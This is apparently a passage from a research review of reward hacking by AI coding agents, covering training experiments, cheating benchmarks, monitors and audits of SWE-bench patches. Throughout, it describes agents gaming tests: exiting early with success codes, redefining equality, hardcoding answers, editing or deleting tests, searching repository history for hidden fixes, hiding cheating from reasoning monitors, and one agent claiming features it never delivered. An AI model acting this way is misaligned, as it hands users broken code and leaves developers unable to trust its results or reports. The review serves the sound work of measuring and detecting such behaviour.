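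The runs were too short to show the long-term effect of a persistent error. By the study's counts, each run had 6,400 attempts, so each task came up only about three times, with eight attempts each time. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 9 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software repositories. In one comparison, they checked the model's passing patches against stricter tests for 143 tasks. Those tests rejected about 19 per cent of the patches throughout training, so again the rate did not grow. But this model also saw each task only two or three times.

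### Models that learned to exploit the grader

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a frontier reasoning model that OpenAI trained on coding tasks. The model found two ways to pass the tests without solving the tasks. It could exit the program with a success code before all the tests ran, or raise an exception that made the test framework skip them. Both methods worked on many tasks and became more common during training. A second model that read the first one's written reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that saw only its actions. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the cheating fell at first, but with more training the model kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

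In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic set out to produce a model that hacks. They told a pretrained model about several exploits, either in its prompt or in synthetic documents added to its training text, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where those exploits worked. One exploit was to return an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in settings unrelated to the tests, for example by attempting to sabotage code. Because the researchers told the model about the exploits, the experiment cannot show how soon a model would have found them on its own.

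*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, describes a version of Qwen-Turbo that learned to look up answers. The team trained it on bug fixes from public projects, where the original fix may still be available online or in the project's history. They blocked the obvious leaks by cutting later commits from the history and disabling network access where the task did not need it, then reviewed the model's training attempts. Attempts that retrieved a finished solution made up 4 per cent of the total and passed 72 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the evaluation scripts were twice as common, at 8 per cent, but passed only 41 per cent of the time, so the reward favoured retrieval.

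The team then trained the model with a monitor that searched each attempt's record for such shortcuts and cut the reward when it found one. Because the model kept finding new shortcuts, the team updated the monitor's list of patterns during training. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests but triggered the monitor fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, and the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The total pass rate was 69 per cent without the monitor and 61 per cent with it, so a developer who looked only at the test results would have chosen the model that cheated more. The same kind of monitor set the penalty and measured the outcome, so the 0.56 per cent leaves out any shortcuts the model learned to hide from it.

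EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had trouble getting models to hack at all. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each exploit has a flawed grader that accepts it and a secure grader that rejects it, to show when a model has used it. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as logs or specifications, from which a model could work out the exploit. The researchers trained mainly Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and varied the training method in many ways. Hacking grew very slowly unless they told the model to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two graders' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks in that gap were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed graders missed.

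The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent.

### What separates these results

| Experiment | Model | Flaw in the reward | Result of training |
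|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Missing tests, different for each task | Disputed passes stayed at about 15% of rewarded programs for the main model |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 billion parameters | Missing tests, different for each task | Stricter tests rejected about 19% of passing patches throughout |
| EleutherAI | Qwen 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters | 26 planted exploits | Hacking grew slowly unless the prompt asked for it |
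| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic model told about exploits | A few exploits that work on many tasks | The model learned to hack |
| Baker and colleagues | OpenAI frontier reasoning model | Two exploits that work on many tasks | Both exploits spread |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Qwen-Turbo | Solutions that an agent could look up | 38% of attempts triggered the monitor |

The clearest difference is whether the same trick works on many tasks. A model that learns to exit early on one task can do the same on the next, so every success reinforces the same behaviour. When MBPP's tests miss a mistake, such as mishandling an empty string, that mistake doesn't help the model on other exercises. With about three visits to each task, there was also little time to reinforce any particular mistake.

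The model also has to try an exploit before training can reward it. If it does so in one attempt in 1,000, only 0.8 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain an example. At one attempt in 20, 34 per cent do. Strong reasoning models are more likely to stumble on an exploit, and the Anthropic researchers raised the rate by telling their model what to try. But Qwen 3 32B, which found as many exploits as GPT-OSS when told to look, used few of them unprompted. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models do not readily carry a habit of hacking from one problem to the next.

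None of these experiments varied model size, training length and type of exploit separately, so the effect of each remains uncertain. The comparison between Qwen and GPT-OSS comes closest, since both models had the same examples and faced the same exploits. It shows that model family can matter even when the flaws in the reward are identical. The flat rates in the two experiments with missing tests are therefore weak evidence about how a stronger model would behave if it trained for longer on a grader it can bypass.

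### Finding the errors in training data

A model learns from whatever its tests accept, even if it never cheats, so several groups have audited the training data. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 5,016 recorded sessions used to fine-tune the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches and their reference fixes on inputs written by a language model. About 61 per cent of the patches behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, but many of the differences were harmless. For 169 patches, the difference appeared on an input described in the bug report, and a model reviewer judged 60 of these to be wrong fixes, or 6.9 per cent of the 873. A second model reviewer agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged 32 other patches wrong, so the share judged wrong is 6.4 per cent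 if both reviewers must agree and 10.5 per cent if one is enough.

One of the wrong fixes treated the exact path used in the test as a special case. Another checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. The same method gave rates of 5.4 per cent in R2E-Gym and 2.3 per cent in Open-SWE-Traces, two other public training sets. Language models made all these judgements, with no human labels to check them against.

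Zhang and colleagues found a much higher rate in SWE-Gym, a set of more than 2,400 repair tasks. They collected 1,854 distinct passing patches from their untrained 9-billion-parameter model and counted 26.1 per cent as false positives. The two audits used patches from different models and looked for largely different faults, so their rates do not measure the same thing. Rajan counted a patch as a false positive only if it differed from the reference on a case in the bug report, whereas Zhang's team looked for existing behaviour that the patch had broken.

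The SWE-Gym audit also looked for false negatives. Two language models examined each check in the tests that a fix has to turn from failing to passing. When a check looked unfair, a coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the bug report, and the team counted an error only if the tests rejected that fix. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55 per cent) had such an error. One test called a private function that the report never mentioned, and another required the exact wording of a warning message. Two authors reviewed 45 of the suspect checks without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed with the verdict on 33.

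These errors were most common in tasks that looked hard. Among the original tasks selected for training, 74 per cent of those the untrained model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved. Some developers drop tasks that a model never solves. This removes many bad tests but few of the ones that affect training, because a group of attempts that all fail produces no update. Flawed tasks that the model never solved accounted for 0.9 per cent of the groups that changed the model, while flawed tasks it sometimes solved accounted for 19.5 per cent. In one group for the warning-message task, all eight patches added the warning, but only the two that reproduced the original sentence passed, so the update pushed the model towards guessing the original wording.

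### Repairing the tests and what it costs

Language models can easily write extra tests to reduce false positives, but those tests can be wrong. Rajan asked a model for tests that would catch known wrong patches on public benchmark tasks, and ran each test on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 per cent) failed on the reference. Some had a wrong import path, and at least one asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour. A developer who used these tests in training without checking them would have denied the reward to correct programs.

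Even a low rate of bad tests does great damage if a program must pass every test. Suppose each generated test has a 1 per cent chance of expecting a wrong answer, independently of the others. A suite of 100 such tests then has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one bad test, which any correct program will fail. A longer suite catches more faults but is also more likely to make its task unsolvable.

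Checking each test against a reference solution prevents much of this, but a test that the reference passes may still catch no bugs. Xu and colleagues train a model to write tests in two stages. In the first, a test earns a reward if the reference solution passes it. In the second, a particular wrong program must also fail it. They found that a small model at first earns the second reward too rarely to learn from it, while the first reward, used alone, encourages trivial tests.

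They also study how to choose among N candidate programs by counting how many generated tests each one passes. Let α be the chance that a test rejects the reference, and δ the chance that it accepts the reference and rejects a given wrong program. If at least one candidate is correct, the tests are independent and δ exceeds α, the chance of choosing a wrong program after K tests is at most

(N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)²/2)

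With 16 candidates and δ − α = 0.3, 127 tests lower this limit to 5 per cent. If false rejections cut the difference to 0.1, reaching 5 per cent takes about 1,140 tests. A few good tests can therefore be more useful than many poor ones.

When a problem has many human solutions, developers can compare them to catch bad tests. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, did this for a collection of programming-contest problems. They generated new inputs, kept those on which the human solutions agreed, and added 430,215 correctness tests this way. A solution labeled correct could fail a new test because the test was invalid, the label was wrong, or the problem was unsuitable. They discarded doubtful tests, solutions and problems, keeping 2,723 of 12,275 problems.

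When Chambon and colleagues simply added a reward for short running time, scores that required both speed and correctness rose by 15 per cent, but the share of correct programs fell by 2 to 4 per cent. They got better results when a program had to be correct to earn any credit for speed.

The SWE-Gym team tested whether better data produces better models. They trained their 9-billion-parameter model on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. They built the audited set by removing or replacing tasks with false negatives and, for 42 tasks, adding the missing requirement to the description. For the last set, they also added tests against false positives to 143 of the audited tasks. The table gives the share of held-out tasks solved on two benchmarks of real software changes.

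| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited for false negatives | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with tests against false positives | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks raised scores on the two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points compared with training on the original tasks. The two task sets were the same size and similar in difficulty, but individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Replacing the tasks that the model never solved gave no such gain. The added tests did not detectably change the results either, although they lowered the training reward on the 143 tasks by about 13 points. Patches from the earlier runs lost about as much when the team regraded them with the new tests,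 so nearly all of that drop came from stricter grading rather than a change in the model.

False positives may still be harmful. The new tests caught only a quarter of them, and the two benchmarks use ordinary test suites that may also accept wrong patches. In the Arctic-SWE project, Liu and colleagues reported a gain from strengthening tests they had found too loose in 4,889 tasks, but they relied on single runs. In SWE-Gym, the evidence is stronger for removing false negatives than for removing false positives.

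Stricter tests have to accept fewer wrong programs without rejecting more correct ones, and checking the tests against a reference solution does not always ensure this. In one MBPP+ exercise, a program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution has a bug and returns 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1. The extra tests take their expected answers from that solution, so it passes all 102, while a correct program fails 48.

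## Experiments that measure how coding agents game tests

The training experiments varied the reward and recorded what a model learned from it. Other researchers give an already trained model coding tasks with tests and count how often it games the tests. They need a way to tell undeserved passes from legitimate ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the tests contradict the specification, so that a correct program always fails. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and colleagues) leaves the expected answers where the agent can reach them and compares several ways of detecting agents that use them. *SpecBench* (Zhao and colleagues) scores each program twice, on visible tests and on held-out tests of a different kind.

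### Tests that no correct program can pass

Zhong and colleagues took 103 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix reported bugs in real Python projects. They altered the tests of each task in two ways. For the saturating adder, their "one-off" change would change the expected result of 200 + 100 from 255 to 254. Their "conflicting" change would keep the original test and add a second with 254 as the expected result for the same input. A correct adder fails both suites, and an adder can pass the conflicting one only by giving two different answers to the same sum.

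Passing an altered test suite proves that an agent took a shortcut only if the suite can't be passed without one. A language model wrote the alterations, so the researchers ran each altered SWE-bench suite on the original bug fix and on the unrepaired code, and discarded the suite if either version passed. This removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off changes and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they could not run this check on it.

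The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were not to edit them, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. They had up to ten submissions and, after each one, saw which tests had failed.

Zhong and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have since replaced them all, so the rates don't describe current models. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, *ImpossibleBench* gives cheating rates of 76 per cent for GPT-5, 70 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54 for Claude Opus 4.1, 48 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39 for OpenAI's o3. On the conflicting version, GPT-5's rate fell to 54 per cent and o3's rose to 49. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The models cheated far less on the contest problems. GPT-5's rate on the one-off version was 2.9 per cent, or three tasks out of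 103, which a few faulty alterations could explain.

The agents passed the tests in four ways. They edited the tests, wrote code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected value, kept a hidden count of calls so that a repeated call returned a different result, or redefined equality. GPT-5, for example, wrapped an error code in an object that counts as equal to any string. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 each used all four methods regularly, while the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their passes.

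An agent that edits the tests may still deliver correct code. In one example, Sonnet 3.7 broke an explicit instruction by reversing a false assertion, and added a comment explaining why the original could not be right. Gabor and colleagues make this objection and call such behaviour arguably desirable. The 54 per cent cheating rate for Opus 4.1 therefore measures how often the model achieved a pass that its instructions had ruled out, not how many of its programs were wrong.

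Small changes to the set-up moved the rates a great deal:

| Change | Tasks | Effect on the cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of the loosest | Conflicting contest problems | GPT-5: 92% to 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a looser one | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: 66% to 54%; Opus 4.1: 55% to 50% |
| Several submissions instead of one | Conflicting SWE-bench | Average of all models: 33% to 38% |
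| Option to stop and ask for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12% |
| Hidden tests | SWE-bench | Near zero for the models tested |

Under the loosest prompt, the agent was asked to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests. Doing both is impossible on these tasks, so an agent that cheated was still following one of its instructions. A slightly stricter prompt dropped the demand to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated at rates above 85 per cent. Opus 4.1 used the option to stop much less. Hiding the tests also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and prevented agents from editing the tests, but they could still special-case the inputs.

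Because every pass on these tasks should be a shortcut, the records are also good for testing automatic monitors. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read the records and flag cheating. The monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on the contest problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench. In one case, an agent kept an outdated setting it was told to replace, because the altered test required it, and the monitor accepted its explanation that this was for "backward compatibility".

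### Solvable problems with the answers lying around

A developer can learn little from an impossible task about how an agent behaves when an honest solution exists. For each of 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, Gabor and colleagues gave the agent a folder with four files: the problem, a solution template, the visible test cases with their answers, and the script that runs them. The agent had ten minutes and could read or change any of the files. The researchers had first held out 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten.

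Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that their tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. The table gives the results on the other 145 for three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies have since replaced all three models, which date from 2025.

| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
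|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Legitimate but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hardcoded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Altered the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Clear hacking was rare, but on the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hardcoded answers in four, Claude Code in three and Gemini in two. Gabor and colleagues compare this with the impossible contest problems, where GPT-5 almost never cheated and Sonnet 4 cheated about 5 per cent of the time. They suggest that a model will more readily hardcode an answer that is valid but oddly specific than one that is plainly wrong, though nine problems are too few to settle this.

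The researchers also ran ten models in the same set-up, including the 2026 models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Across all ten, the hacking rate showed no significant trend over time. It fell among Anthropic's reasoning models as they improved, but the problems stayed the same, and a model gains less from cheating on a problem it can solve. The researchers could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks.

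The comparison of detectors is the more lasting part of the study. Checking for edits to the test files flagged six Gemini submissions on the unambiguous problems, all of them correct programs. In five, the agent had passed the tests and then deleted them, apparently out of a trained habit of tidying up. In the sixth, it had removed the time limit from the test script, which the researchers counted as a hack.

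Language models that read the submitted code detected hacks well. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 made one false accusation and missed no known hack. But human reviewers mainly examined the 27 cases that GPT-5 or another detector had flagged and checked only a sample of the rest, so "missed no known hack" means that GPT-5 caught whatever the other methods caught. The set had only about a dozen hacks, too few to rank the better judges. Contest solutions are short single files, where a table of stored answers is easy to spot. The weak results of the SWE-bench monitors suggest that hacks are much harder to detect in larger codebases.

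Held-out tests detected few reward hacks. Over all 154 problems and three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Reviewers judged seven of them to be reward hacks, three to be heuristic solutions and four to be honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. The held-out tests also did not detect some hacking because an agent can hardcode answers and still fail the visible tests, as happened in two of Claude Code's three attempts at hardcoding on the unambiguous problems.

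### Visible tests of the parts, held-out tests of the whole

Zhao and colleagues ask agents to write much larger programs. Their 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, whose reference implementation has about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking one feature. An average of 93 held-out tests per task then check combinations of the same features. They define the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests.

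They did about 2,000 runs using Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent called OpenCode with several other models. An outer program prompted the agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code to develop further. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, so these results also describe an earlier generation of models.

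Almost all the visible scores were close to the maximum, so they were of little use for comparing agents, but the held-out scores differed widely. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and held-out scores with each of the three search strategies. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest models still had one. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often widened.

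The paper's abstract reports that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, measured as the length of the reference implementation. In the body, the researchers give the figure as 27 and apply it to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. They write that the average gap also grows, but they give no rate. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

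The number of visible tests hardly changed with program size, which could explain much of the growth. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, although the larger tasks' reference programs are about nine times as long. That is about ten tests per thousand lines for the small tasks and a little over one for the large. An agent that behaved the same way on both would leave more untested mistakes in the larger program. The experiment did not vary size and test density separately, so the slope does not show that agents become more inclined to cheat as programs grow.

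In the most striking case, Codex was asked to write a C compiler on a machine that already had GCC, a standard one. It ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored what each one printed in a 2,900-line hash table, keyed by a hash of the program's source code. The "compiler" it submitted hashed its input, looked up the stored output and produced a program that printed it. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

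Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search strategy, AIDE, picks the program with the highest score on the visible tests, so it chose the table. Stopping the search earlier would have produced a better compiler.

Such exploits were rare. Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by hand and found that far more failures came from features that worked alone but not together. In one SQL database, the agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and each piece passed its own tests. But when a query joined two tables and then grouped by a column from the second, the grouping code had no record of that column. The database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones. The researchers say the agent was not deliberately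 hacking here.

They also gave agents visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. A change in the gap is hard to interpret without the two pass rates it is calculated from, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero, as some of the broken C compilers in the study did.

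### Gaming or ordinary incompetence

Bugs can also produce a large gap, even when the agent has not gamed the tests. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 95 per cent of the time, and each held-out test needs five features to work at once. If the errors are independent, the program passes 95 per cent of the single-feature tests and 0.95^5, or 77 per cent, of the five-feature tests, a gap of 18 points.

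Zhao and colleagues tested a real example, a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its makers had checked it against more than 900 programs from GCC's own test collection. Nobody had optimised it for *SpecBench*, where it passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The GCC collection checks that valid programs run properly but not that invalid ones are rejected. The researchers also call this reward hacking, which fits the broad sense of the term, though a careful human team could have missed the same problem.

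In an appendix, the same group reports an earlier study in which three models tried to speed up 43 kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The researchers judged each attempt by its outcome, counting it as a hack if the kernel ran faster by itself but training a full AI model with that kernel did not get faster. By this rule, 73.8 per cent of the attempts were hacks. Some surely were, since the models could specialise a kernel to the few input shapes in the public test. But if a kernel takes 2 per cent of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1 per cent, which ordinary variation in timing could hide, so the rule could also count an honest improvement as a hack.

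Each benchmark therefore detects something different, and can go wrong in its own way:

| Benchmark | What the rate counts | Honest work it may count | Gaming it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* | Passes on contradictory tests | Correcting a false test | Attempts that fail, and shortcuts taken only when the tests are sound |
| *EvilGenie* (Gabor and colleagues) | Hacks that a human reviewer confirms | Little, apart from borderline cases | Hacks that no detector flags |
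| *SpecBench* (Zhao and colleagues) | Visible pass rate minus held-out pass rate | Ordinary bugs | Shortcuts that also pass the held-out tests |

The studies in the table seem to disagree about stronger models because getting past a contradictory test and combining features properly both take skill. More capable models therefore got past contradictory tests more often, but had smaller gaps when features had to be combined. Neither trend by itself shows that a model has become more or less inclined to cheat.

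The two conclusions about held-out tests are compatible for a similar reason. Gabor and colleagues drew their held-out tests at random from the same pool as the visible tests, so both sets shared any weakness in the pool. The three heuristic solutions passed every test because the pool contained too few of the inputs that would have broken them. Zhao and colleagues wrote held-out tests of a kind the agent had not seen, which can reveal faults that more tests like the visible ones would miss.

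The two studies also had different purposes. Gabor and colleagues wanted to find agents that cheated, and a judge who reads the code can see a stored answer. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether the program worked, and a model judge cannot easily find one missing connection in 30,000 lines of database code. A developer deciding whether to ship a program needs evidence that it works, even if no agent cheats.

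### A full score without the requested library

Held-out tests can also accept a program that is not what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents at Microsoft to rebuild a sortable data table. The agents had a working version in React and had to recreate it in Angular, another framework for building web pages, as a library that other programmers could reuse. Both agents used GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5.

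The researchers had 222 tests that a correct rebuild would pass. In one condition, the agents never saw or ran the tests. In another, they could run them, and the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the last, they could run the tests, but the instructions omitted that warning and some other guidance. Agents that ran the tests saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not the test code.

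A browser test needs a page to click on, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use the library. The researchers checked whether the demo used the library for selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and navigating by keyboard. Each agent had three runs per condition.

| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
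| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165 to 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with the warning | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without it | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148 to 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with the warning | 161 to 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without it | 221 to 222 | 3 of 3 |

In the seven runs that bypassed the library, the agent had written at least one of the four functions directly into the demo. Sometimes the library contained an unused second copy, and sometimes it had no working version. This did not affect the score because the demo behaved correctly. In the run that scored 161, GPT-5.5 had access to the tests but never ran them. It built a real but incomplete library, as agents did in the runs without access.

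To confirm the result, Ma and colleagues disabled the suspect library code and reran the tests. All 29 resizing tests still passed without the resizing code from one GPT-5.5 run. When they did the same to a Claude run that used its library properly, 12 of the 29 failed. They confirmed in the same way that all twelve unused library functions they had found were dead code. One GPT-5.5 run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, but its closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the components it had delivered.

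The comparison with the six runs that had no tests is weaker than it looks, because the agents in those runs built no demo and so could not have hidden the functions in one. The researchers scored those runs with their own demos, which called the library. Two other differences support the same conclusion without this problem. In each of the three Claude runs without tests, Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files and included the file needed to publish the library. In the six Claude runs with tests, it did neither, even where the library worked.

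Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the agents could not read them. It still fits the broad sense of the term, since the agents got full marks for a library that other programmers could not use. The researchers leave open whether the agents did this knowingly. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate. But the closing messages that described a finished library are consistent with an agent that had lost track of its own work. The 18 runs on one task are enough to show that this can happen with production tools, but not to estimate how often it does.

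### Rates for the newest models

Newer models still cheat in these experiments. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models unseen repair tasks in an environment built so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answer anyway. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, some went on to search the raw storage behind that history, and some searched the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

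In Gui's study, the attempts clustered on the hardest problems, whereas Zhong and colleagues found most cheating on tasks that were easy in their original form. The two studies count different events. Gui counts attempts, which an agent has more reason to make when it is stuck. Zhong and colleagues count passes on impossible tasks, which require the agent to finish the job and then get round the bad test. On a hard task, it may run out of time first.

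Gui argues that the models were trained in environments that leaked answers and learned there to search for them. This is plausible, because the Qwen Team saw its own model develop the same habit in training. But a finished model's behaviour alone cannot show where the habit came from.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, has published a broader comparison, *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of task, including mathematical research, office work, visual tasks and coding. In each task, the agent is expected to work honestly but has a way to cheat. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’ on tasks*, the researchers look for behaviour such as finding a hidden answer key, copying a competitor's work or using an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

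Gray Swan, an AI security company, includes reward hacking among the 17 criteria in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to the news site Fakti.bg, the company counts cases where a model pursues a higher score without completing the task. The table lists Gray Swan's rates beside those IT Brew reports for the Center's benchmark.

| Developer | Center for AI Safety | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | not reported | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
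| Anthropic | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Meta | 39% (Muse Spark 1.3) | not reported |
| DeepSeek | 75% | not reported |
| Google | 75% (Gemini) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 78% (Grok) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Both sources report low rates for Claude and high rates for Grok and Gemini, which is some evidence of a real difference between developers. The rates are not directly comparable between the two columns. Opus 5.5 has 11 per cent in one and 4.1 per cent in the other, and the Gemini and Grok versions may not match. An OpenAI model has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's results, but any OpenAI model that the Center tested must have scored at least 39 per cent, because IT Brew names Muse Spark as the second most honest model after Opus 5.5.

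The Center gives its ten categories equal weight, so 11 per cent overall could mean 11 per cent in each category, or constant cheating in one and about 1 per cent in the others. One category, sycophancy, uses a sliding score instead of a count, so the total is not strictly a probability of cheating. Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from 25 scenarios, a small sample of the ways an agent could cheat. A single failure in 25 would already be 4 per cent, so the company must have run each scenario several times or used partial scores.

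*CheatBench* includes a warning that a low score shows only that an agent "did not take the opportunities we planted". Neither column gives the share of programs that are wrong. An agent that copies a planted answer may submit correct code, while one that shortens the adder so that it returns 44 instead of 255 on overflow has submitted wrong code. A benchmark of planted opportunities to cheat would record the second agent as honest, because it looked up no answers, changed no tests and broke no rules.

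## Audits of benchmark scores and records of real coding sessions

Researchers can also study work that agents did outside experiments designed to catch them cheating. Many benchmarks publish the programs behind their scores, so auditors can run new tests on them later, and transcripts record coding agents' sessions with real users. Auditors don't know in advance which code passed its tests despite being wrong, so each audit needs its own rule for deciding that a program is wrong.

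### New tests for old answers

The method goes back to EvalPlus, which Liu, Xia and colleagues released in 2023 and which supplied the larger test suites in Zhang's training experiment. They expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, about 80-fold, and pass rates fell by up to 28.9 per cent, depending on the model. Because each exercise asks for a small function, a program can generate many inputs and run a reference solution to get the expected outputs.

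SWE-bench, whose bug-fixing tasks *ImpossibleBench* altered, is harder to extend. Its grader runs the tests that came with the developers' fix. The developers wrote those tests to check one patch and had no reason to make them catch errors in thousands of others. In 2024 a manual audit called SWE-Bench+ excluded patches that had passed because of weak tests or a leaked solution, and one agent's score fell from 12.47 to 3.97 per cent.

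OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that 93 professional developers screened for quality. *UTBoost* (2025) adds tests written by a language model and a more accurate parser for the test logs. It identifies 169 wrong patches that the Verified grader had accepted, and 176 in a smaller selection called SWE-bench Lite. About a quarter of the entries on the Verified leaderboard changed rank. The leading agent, from Amazon, lost seven of its 275 passes and the runner-up lost three of its 271, leaving them tied at 268.

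Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched much harder. They collected the 11,041 patches that the 30 best agents on the leaderboard had used to pass Verified tasks by the end of 2025. For each task, a language model first wrote tests for code that the official fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed both the existing tests and the new ones, and added tests to reject those patches. This is mutation testing with faults that resemble plausible attempts at the task.

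The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8 per cent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and its rank from first to fifth. When Yu and colleagues ran the *UTBoost* tests on the same patches, only 105 failed. The number of wrong patches an audit finds therefore depends heavily on the tests it uses, and even the larger number may be too low. Tests aimed at unexecuted code raised the number of tasks with at least one rejected patch only from 190 to 198, while the tests aimed at wrong patches raised it to 251.

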